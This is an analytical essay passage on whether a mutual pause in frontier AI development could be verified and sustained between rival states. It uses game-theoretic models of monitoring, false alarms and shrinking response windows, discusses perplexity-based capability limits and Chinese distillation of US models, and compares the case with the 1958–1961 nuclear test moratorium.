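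The accused country must also decide whether to race. It knows it is innocent, but if it learns of the alarm, it also knows its accuser is close to racing. If it puts the chance that the accuser will race above one-third, it should race first. The accuser can foresee this, which gives it another reason to race. American officials had a similar worry about hidden Soviet tests during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961.

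False alarms would also be common at these rates. If two honest countries each checked the other once a year, they would have an 11 percent chance of avoiding a false alarm for five years. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5 percent raises that chance to 60 percent. But an alarm from the more accurate system would imply a 64 percent chance that the country was cheating, so an honest country that set it off would face more suspicion.

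With the original error rates, one check that finds nothing lowers suspicion of cheating from 10 percent to just under 3, so an alarm the next year only brings it back to 10. A hold is therefore especially fragile at the start, before it has a record of clean checks, though an old record is less reassuring if a rival's reasons for cheating have changed.

### Why countries refuse better inspections

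More intrusive inspections could reduce both kinds of error, and inspections good enough to expose any cheating would remove the need for trust. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to such inspections because they also reveal other military secrets. A workable deal has to reveal enough to reassure the inspecting side without endangering the security of the side being inspected. Sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

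Their model leaves out the cost of monitoring itself, which they consider small beside the cost of arming. One state might arm in secret, and the other relies on spies and satellites to catch it. A deal without inspections is possible only if:

d × (p + m(1 − p)) × B ≥ d × p × G − k

Here p is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that the other side detects the effort if it doesn't succeed. B is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, G is the state's gain from success compared with being punished, k is the cost of the effort, and d is the discount factor. The left side is what the state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

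If d = 0.99, p = 0.1, B = 5 and k = 0.2, for example, the other side has to detect at least 29 percent of failed attempts when G is 20 and 96 percent when G is 50. A bigger prize therefore requires much better monitoring, which spies and satellites may be unable to provide.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a country that looked guilty because it was protecting itself. It obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections never convinced other governments that the weapons programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

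Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the interwar years and the Cold War. Britain resisted interwar inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. Vaynman argues in a later book that political upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can make intensive verification possible even between states that expect each other to cheat.

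Coe and Vaynman's model explains why rivals settle for weak monitoring. But it assumes that monitors can miss cheating and never raise a false alarm, so it leaves out one danger of weak monitoring, which is that a rival may be wrongly suspected of cheating.

For AI, how severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors need to see. In a data center, they would learn how many chips it has and how its power and cooling work. A rival could use this to plan sabotage, but satellite images already reveal some of it. Model weights, the parameters a model has learned, are more sensitive, because anyone who copied them would have the model without paying to train it. Inspectors could instead test the model on its owner's computers, but they would still need to know that the owner had shown them its best model.

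Algorithms are probably the hardest to inspect safely, because an inspector could carry away a good idea just by remembering it. This problem has already come up in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually good access to the company. Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

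Anthropic ran into a similar difficulty with its Mythos Preview model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Its most direct evidence for this was the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive. An AI company would presumably share even less with inspectors from a rival country.

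### What monitoring can and cannot see

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track because frontier training needs thousands of them and the supply chain is concentrated. Scher and colleagues would find existing chips through mandatory reports, intelligence, whistleblowers and monitoring of power consumption. They would also ban clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites.

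Inspectors can find the chips without learning what they are used for, because the same data center can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. This is an example of the difficulty that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses but keep its civilian ones. Chips that report their own use could solve this problem, but until they are ready, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access.

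Such inspectors can see large training runs, but a run's size is an imperfect guide to the model's capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that planned laws assumed progress came from bigger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before answering. Pretraining has since sped up again, so large runs are still worth watching, but inspectors who watched only those runs would miss much of the progress.

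Algorithmic progress is much harder to observe, and experts disagree even about its usual pace. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of threefold. Over two years, those rates compound to 36-fold and 9-fold reductions. If a rival's new model is surprisingly good, a government that believes the lower estimate may suspect a hidden data center when the rival has only improved its algorithms.

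Small experiments are very hard to detect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations, and 16 H100s at half their peak speed could complete a run of that size in about two weeks. The draft has to rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its ban on dangerous research.

Outsiders also know little about how labs use their unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These reports would help reveal gains in research productivity that a limit on training does not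 capture, but they depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

### The dispute over perplexity

An ambiguous limit makes this worse, because the parties can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether someone cheated. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal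 as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next, which gives the log-perplexity, or loss. A model that always assigned the right token a 40 percent chance would score 0.92, and one that assigned it 50 percent would score 0.69. Because a lower score is better, a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

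OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that labs would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the company's own scores and acknowledged that doing so would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

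Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), labs can also shift a model's loss by changing how they train or evaluate it, and a limit could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

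Kaplan's comparison of loss with an index of overall capability shows how much the measure can miss:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum of 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow the company.

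Suspicion of cheating would matter more now, because pretraining progress appears to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Even this is open to dispute, since OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

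Comparing labs is harder. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix my example, but someone would still have to set the rule.

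Deliberate gaming of a perplexity limit is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some real text a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the lab's training algorithms and datasets, which are the secrets it most wants to protect.

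A rival may not be able to tell whether a lab is gaming the limit. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a lab that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. The lab might have good engineering reasons for doing so, but a rival could see a capable model with a suspiciously poor score.

An ambiguous rule therefore raises the rate of false alarms, possibly without the parties realizing it. Suppose half of all honest labs would make a change that looked like gaming. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, an alarm should raise a rival's suspicion from 10 percent to only 15 percent. If the rival wrongly believes that only one honest lab in five would make such a change, its suspicion rises to 31 percent.

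Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speedup of AI research. That would catch more progress but would also give the parties more results to argue about, unless they decided in advance how to weigh them.

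### Responding to unclear evidence

Regular exchanges of data can make innocent activity easier to recognize. If a country has already reported a new data center, satellite images of the building shouldn't alarm its rival. But inspectors still have to check the reports, and the exchange may stop when the parties need it most. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine. Once countries rely on such reports, a halt in reporting may look like evidence of cheating.

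Consultation lets the accused explain and the accuser check again before anyone retaliates. In the original example, a second check that finds nothing lowers suspicion from 31 percent back to 10 percent, while a second alarm raises it to 64 percent. If two honest countries acted only after two consecutive alarms, their chance of getting through five annual rounds without a false accusation would rise from 11 percent to 66 percent. But each round would catch only 64 percent of real breaches instead of 80 percent, and a cheater could keep working during the talks. The second check also has to be independent, because two teams reading the same ambiguous log may make the same mistake.

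A country can also respond in proportion to the evidence. Suppose that, in the first row of the payoff table, it can prepare to restart without advancing. This lowers its payoff by 0.1 if the rival is honest but raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 if the rival is cheating. Preparing is the best choice when suspicion is between 20 and 50 percent. After the alarm, preparing is worth 1.91, more than either holding or racing, and it lets the country act on the evidence without ending the hold.

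Patience with suspected violations can also protect a cheater. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A rival that expects every accusation to lead only to more meetings has less reason to comply.

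A measured response can also bring back the security dilemma. An innocent rival that sees a country preparing to restart may prepare too, and each will then have new evidence against the other. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which preparations are allowed after an unexplained alarm and letting inspectors monitor those preparations, though inspectors would then learn how fast each side could race.

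## How the time to respond shrinks during a pause

A country that can restart quickly has less to fear from a rival's secret advance if it finds out in time. Its response window is the time it has to respond before the advance becomes decisive. In Gan's model, this window shrinks with every month of a pause, even if both countries comply and the gap between their AI systems stays the same.

The model has a leader and a follower. Both stop when the leader's AI can automate the engineering work behind AI research. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

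### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader, for example by adopting its algorithms or training on its models' outputs. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up, but the follower's own research does not.

If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after T* months:

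T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

- **G** is the capability gap when the leader halts.
- **δ** is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.
- **a** is the progress the follower makes each month by its own research.
- **u** is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, so it gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Then δ = 0.133 and u = 3.9, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds 6.7 points a month, and near the end it gains little more than 3.4 points a month in total.

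The 12 months is an assumption of the model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Gan works backward from these estimates to calculate what share of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. For a six-month lead, the formula gives 80 percent, and Gan's full simulation, which includes growing computing power, gives 81 percent.

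### How much monitoring a hold needs

Let m be the monitoring rate, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. If the response window is w months, they catch the cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts and the cheater gets the payoff for a race, R = 1.0. A cheater that escapes gets T = 3.2, and one that had complied would have got C = 2.5. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

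m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it equals ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the monthly rate of findings, m, has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, inspectors would catch only 32 percent of cheaters in time, but that is enough because a cheater's average payoff falls to 2.5.

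This is a weak kind of safety, because a rival that wanted dominance more than the rival in the model does might cheat anyway. If it did, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from holding instead of racing, which is C − R = 1.5. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If either country's window is shorter than that, monitoring good enough to deter that country costs more than the hold is worth. If both windows are longer, cooperation is possible, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

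### Why the window shrinks

Companies can keep building data centers to serve their customers during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret program that starts a year into the pause would then do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and a program that starts two years in would do it four times as fast. All three have the same distance to cover, but the last still needs about half as long as the first to catch up because diffusion doesn't speed up.

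| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from holding, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, and from month 18.9 the hold is worth less than that after subtracting the cost of inspections. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

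Observers who measured only the two countries' models would see no change. A fixed inspection standard can also become useless even if no one relaxes it. Finding a breach within ten months is good enough at the start of the pause, but if the follower begins a breach at month 12, it overtakes the leader 8.6 months later. Gan suggests standards that tighten over time or an earlier scheduled restart. The forum post *AI breakout time* instead proposes basing the threshold for a pause on how long a skilled team would need to break out, which would build the response window into the terms.

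The AI Futures Project worries that computing power left unused during an agreement is "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress once the agreement collapses, so it included "mutually assured compute destruction" in Plan A.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
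| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55 percent of control in a race, instead of 50 | 10.8 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | never |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the hold lasts until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart.

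Each month of the pause shortens a country's catch-up time by only about a week, so needing one month to restart cancels the reduction from about four months of the pause.

Matched safety research works by making the hold more valuable. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month hold falls by about a third in Gan's simulation, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The simulated risk is much lower than the risk in the game, so the extra six and a half months are only a rough indication.

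A hold is harder when rivals are nearly equal in computing power or in capability. A follower with as much computing power as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months because it relies on its own research, which doesn't fade. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could still begin at half the baseline cost, but not at the full cost.

If the rivals are equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, and monitoring cannot prevent that. The hold therefore cannot start at the baseline cost if a lead of less than 6.89 months of full-speed progress is decisive.

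### Whether the victim would restart

All of this assumes that a country will restart if it catches its rival cheating. It will do so only if racing (R) is better for it than continuing to hold alone (S). In Gan's example, a country that restarts recovers strategic control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. It loses 0.6 to extra development and another 0.2 because a race puts its survival at greater risk. The gain exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

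The threat to answer a breach by racing stops being credible if the risk of catastrophe in a race is above 53 percent, rather than Gan's 40 percent. The victim would then prefer to tolerate the breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter the cheater. A government that is terrified of a race therefore has trouble threatening to start one, but the same fear makes its threats to strike a rival's data centers more credible.

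Gan's simulation produces much higher risks than the 40 percent in the game. A race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, which is too high for the threat to restart to be credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. It can then support cooperation until month 10.4, but the countries would first have to get through six months without a working deterrent.

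A lower risk wouldn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat would be credible from the first day, but avoiding a race would be worth much less. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the countries would give up almost at once, and at half the cost they would last 5.3 months.

### When safety rules at home raise the risk

A leader could also slow down without an agreement. In the simulation, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27 percent. But a mutual pause can last longer, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

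Some domestic safety rules make the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk forces the leader to slow down whenever development becomes too dangerous. This reduces the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. Allowing only older models to do AI research reduces the leader's risk to 68 percent but raises the global risk to 87 percent.

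Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. That gives the follower, which does less safety research, time to reach the same stages. Limiting research to 5 percent of computing power and giving 25 percent to safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

The AI Futures Project prefers risk limits to fixed shares of computing power because risk limits slow development late, when extra time is most useful. This late slowdown also causes the trouble in Gan's simulation. The two positions are easier to reconcile if governments can adjust the limit, and the AI Futures Project suggests relaxing it if China speeds up.

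Gan's finding also depends on the main simulation's assumption that the first country to finish somehow eliminates the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower instead continues independently, the global risk is 99 percent in a race, 99 percent with the ceiling and 97 percent with the older-models rule. The rules then barely reduce the risk, but they don't increase it. The same change raises the remaining risk under a 24-month mutual pause from 7 to 79 percent.

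### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The cost looks high to me, since on the first day monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the hold. Coe and Vaynman treat this cost as small. If it were a tenth of Gan's figure, the critical window would be about three weeks, and the date would depend mostly on how fast countries could respond. With a six-month delay before restarting, cooperation would again end at around month 20.

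Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, however, and leaves out the secrets that inspections can expose.

A bigger problem is that a temporary lead counts as decisive in the model. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader's paused systems. But the follower then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same stage. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that if winning means finishing first, the follower's breakout isn't decisive. The dates apply only if a country can do something irreversible with a brief lead, such as disabling its rival's AI projects.

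If it can't, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the leader becomes the main concern. Gan assumes that a breakout by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive, however late in the pause it began. If growing computing power shortens that time too, cooperation can be sustained only until month 12.4.

In Gan's model, inspectors also never raise a false alarm. The amount of monitoring required rises 69 percent by month 18. If false alarms rise in proportion, the countries will have more of them to investigate and less time for each one.

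Limiting the game to two countries also makes a hold look easier to sustain. A third country outside the hold could keep advancing and learning from the other two. If it joined, the hold would have to satisfy whichever member had the shortest window or the least to gain. On the other hand, the game covers only one round of decisions, and the prospect of renewing the agreement could make cooperation easier.

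### Does China mostly learn from the leader?

The assumed six-month lead fits recent evidence fairly well. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

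It is much harder to check whether 81 percent of China's progress comes from diffusion. The best evidence concerns distillation, which is only one form of diffusion. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says that it significantly shortens their development times.

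Competitors can begin copying a new model very soon after its release. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's claim that four Chinese companies obtained at least 44.8 million responses from Claude. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day. Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, according to the agencies. SCSP reports that Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 163 for Fable 5.

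These accounts come from the US government and a company with a commercial interest in the dispute. They show how much copying took place, but not how much progress it caused. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate China's own advances from the effects of distillation. In a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

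The answer matters a great deal for Gan's dates:

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 | never |

A hold is more likely to succeed if the American officials are right that China depends on copying, because China would then slow down when American companies stopped advancing. If China has kept pace mostly through its own work, it would slow down much less.

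Making copying harder helps in either case. Halving the rate of diffusion, with the follower's own research unchanged, lengthens Gan's estimate of the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. During a hold, a secret program that kept querying American models would also risk detection.

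### How fast is computing power growing?

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which means it quadruples each year. Most of Epoch AI's estimates are lower. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) put the growth in chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

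Slower growth would give a hold more time. If the doubling time were nine months, and the lead and catch-up time still started at six and 12 months, cooperation would remain supportable until about month 27 under Gan's equations.

But raw computing power may be the wrong measure if AI agents do most of the research. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles every five and a half months, slightly faster than Gan assumes. The parties could also agree to limit new chips, which would directly slow the loss of response time, but AI companies would lose some of the revenue that a hold otherwise lets them keep.

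The time to respond also depends on the follower's computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China therefore has about 14 percent as much as the United States. Gan's example assumes that the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. If a secret program could use all of China's chips as productively as American labs use theirs, its research would be nearly three times as fast as Gan assumes, and the window would be shorter than 12 months.

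A secret program couldn't use all of China's chips, because inspectors would be watching most of them, but about an eighth would be enough to match Gan's assumption. Inspectors might also not know about some of the chips. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s, nearly as many as the largest AI data center had in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

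## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

From November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons. They had signed no treaty, and no inspectors checked on them. Then the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb the next day.

The moratorium is one of the closest historical parallels to a capability hold. Wellerstein (2021) explains in *An unearthly spectacle* that stockpiles kept growing while the lack of tests held back the development of better warheads. Researchers can also use declassified records to compare what leaders said with what they had already decided.

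### Matching promises

Public fear of fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions, grew after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Eisenhower complained that year that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced it was halting its own tests. State Department analysts thought Moscow probably saw a ban as a way to keep more countries from getting the bomb without giving up much itself. Washington also had a reason to be interested in a ban. That month, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the United States would probably be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would protect its lead.

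Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors to a suspicious site.

On August 22, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would begin on October 31. All three countries rushed to test in September and October, and the Soviet Union carried out its last tests in early November, after the talks had opened.

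The Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, had opposed the halt. Eisenhower told its former chairman that the commission's position offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." But the halt he chose rested only on matching promises, with no inspections, no agreed procedure for leaving and nobody to judge disputes.

### Could a country hide a test?

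Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because a small underground explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does. In January 1959 the United States announced that data from its latest underground tests showed that many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. Secretary of State Dulles expected the Soviets to see this change of position as a breach of faith, and they refused to reopen the technical questions.

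The Soviets were right to challenge the new figures. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation raised another problem, which was that a country could in theory muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a huge cavity. A 10-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters, equivalent to a sphere 124 meters across, which would cost $2 million to $4 million. If the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 200, a 100-kiloton explosion would look like a half-kiloton one.

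Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 natural events of at least that size each year. He said inspectors would have a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of small tests unless they visited the site of every event. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests seemed impossible to control.

John McCloy, who advised both Eisenhower and Kennedy on disarmament, doubted that anyone could dig such a hole. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader and a former miner, agreed when they met in 1961. But Harold Brown, one of the American scientists at Geneva, reported that Soviet scientists accepted the muffling theory in private and denied it in public.

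Some American officials were willing to accept an imperfect system if it made cheating risky enough. The United States wanted about 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained events above a certain size. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three. If five of 100 unexplained events were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections and a 14 percent chance with three. They would also have to recognize the site, and Brown thought an inspection was very unlikely to succeed.

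Both governments knew that inspectors would see more than test sites. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position." He called inspection a form of espionage, with some reason, since Eisenhower valued it partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. This clearly illustrates the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections good enough to reassure one side endanger the other.

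### Free to resume

At the end of 1959, while the Pentagon was pressing for new tests, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire on December 31 and that the United States would then be free to resume testing. He added that the country would voluntarily continue not to test during the talks, which left the American pause without a fixed term or a formal commitment.

France never joined the moratorium. It tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and kept testing, which let Khrushchev complain that one of America's allies was developing weapons while the Soviet Union was not testing.

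The two sides came closest to a deal in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed a ban on all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union agreed on condition that the smaller tests also stop while scientists from both sides studied how to detect them. The leaders planned to settle the number of inspections and the length of that halt at a summit in Paris in May. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

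President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, faced more pressure to resume testing than Eisenhower had. In March McCloy, his disarmament adviser, told him that the country need not accept what was in effect "a test ban with no safeguards" while the talks dragged on (McCloy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*). According to a covering note to Kennedy, the paper was mainly meant for the Joint Committee, which oversaw atomic energy in Congress.

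By summer the Defense Department wanted underground tests to resume "as soon as it is politically expedient," in the words of Brown, by then its head of research. One argument for resuming was that the United States could not risk standing still because it didn't know what others would do.

### What the experts knew about Soviet cheating

Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to examine the technical case for testing. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, published by the Office of the Historian, began its answer on whether the Soviet Union was cheating with "We do not know." American intelligence had noticed some suspicious activity, but it was equally consistent with work unrelated to nuclear tests. The Soviet Union could have tested underground without American intelligence detecting it.

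The panel nevertheless saw no urgent need to resume. It described three of the four outcomes in the payoff table:

- If neither country tested, the United States would keep some of its technological lead for a while.
- If only the Soviet Union tested, in secret, it could gain superiority after as little as three to four years of extensive testing.
- If both tested, they would probably reach about the same level fairly soon.

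For the United States, this looks like a reason to hold if the Soviet Union held. But for the Soviet Union, mutual restraint (C) meant staying behind, while mutual testing (R) would let it catch up. If Soviet leaders cared mainly about the balance of weapons, they preferred R to C, so they were in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma, because even perfect confidence in American restraint would not have made them want to hold. The panel thought the state of Soviet technology probably gave Moscow a strong incentive to test.

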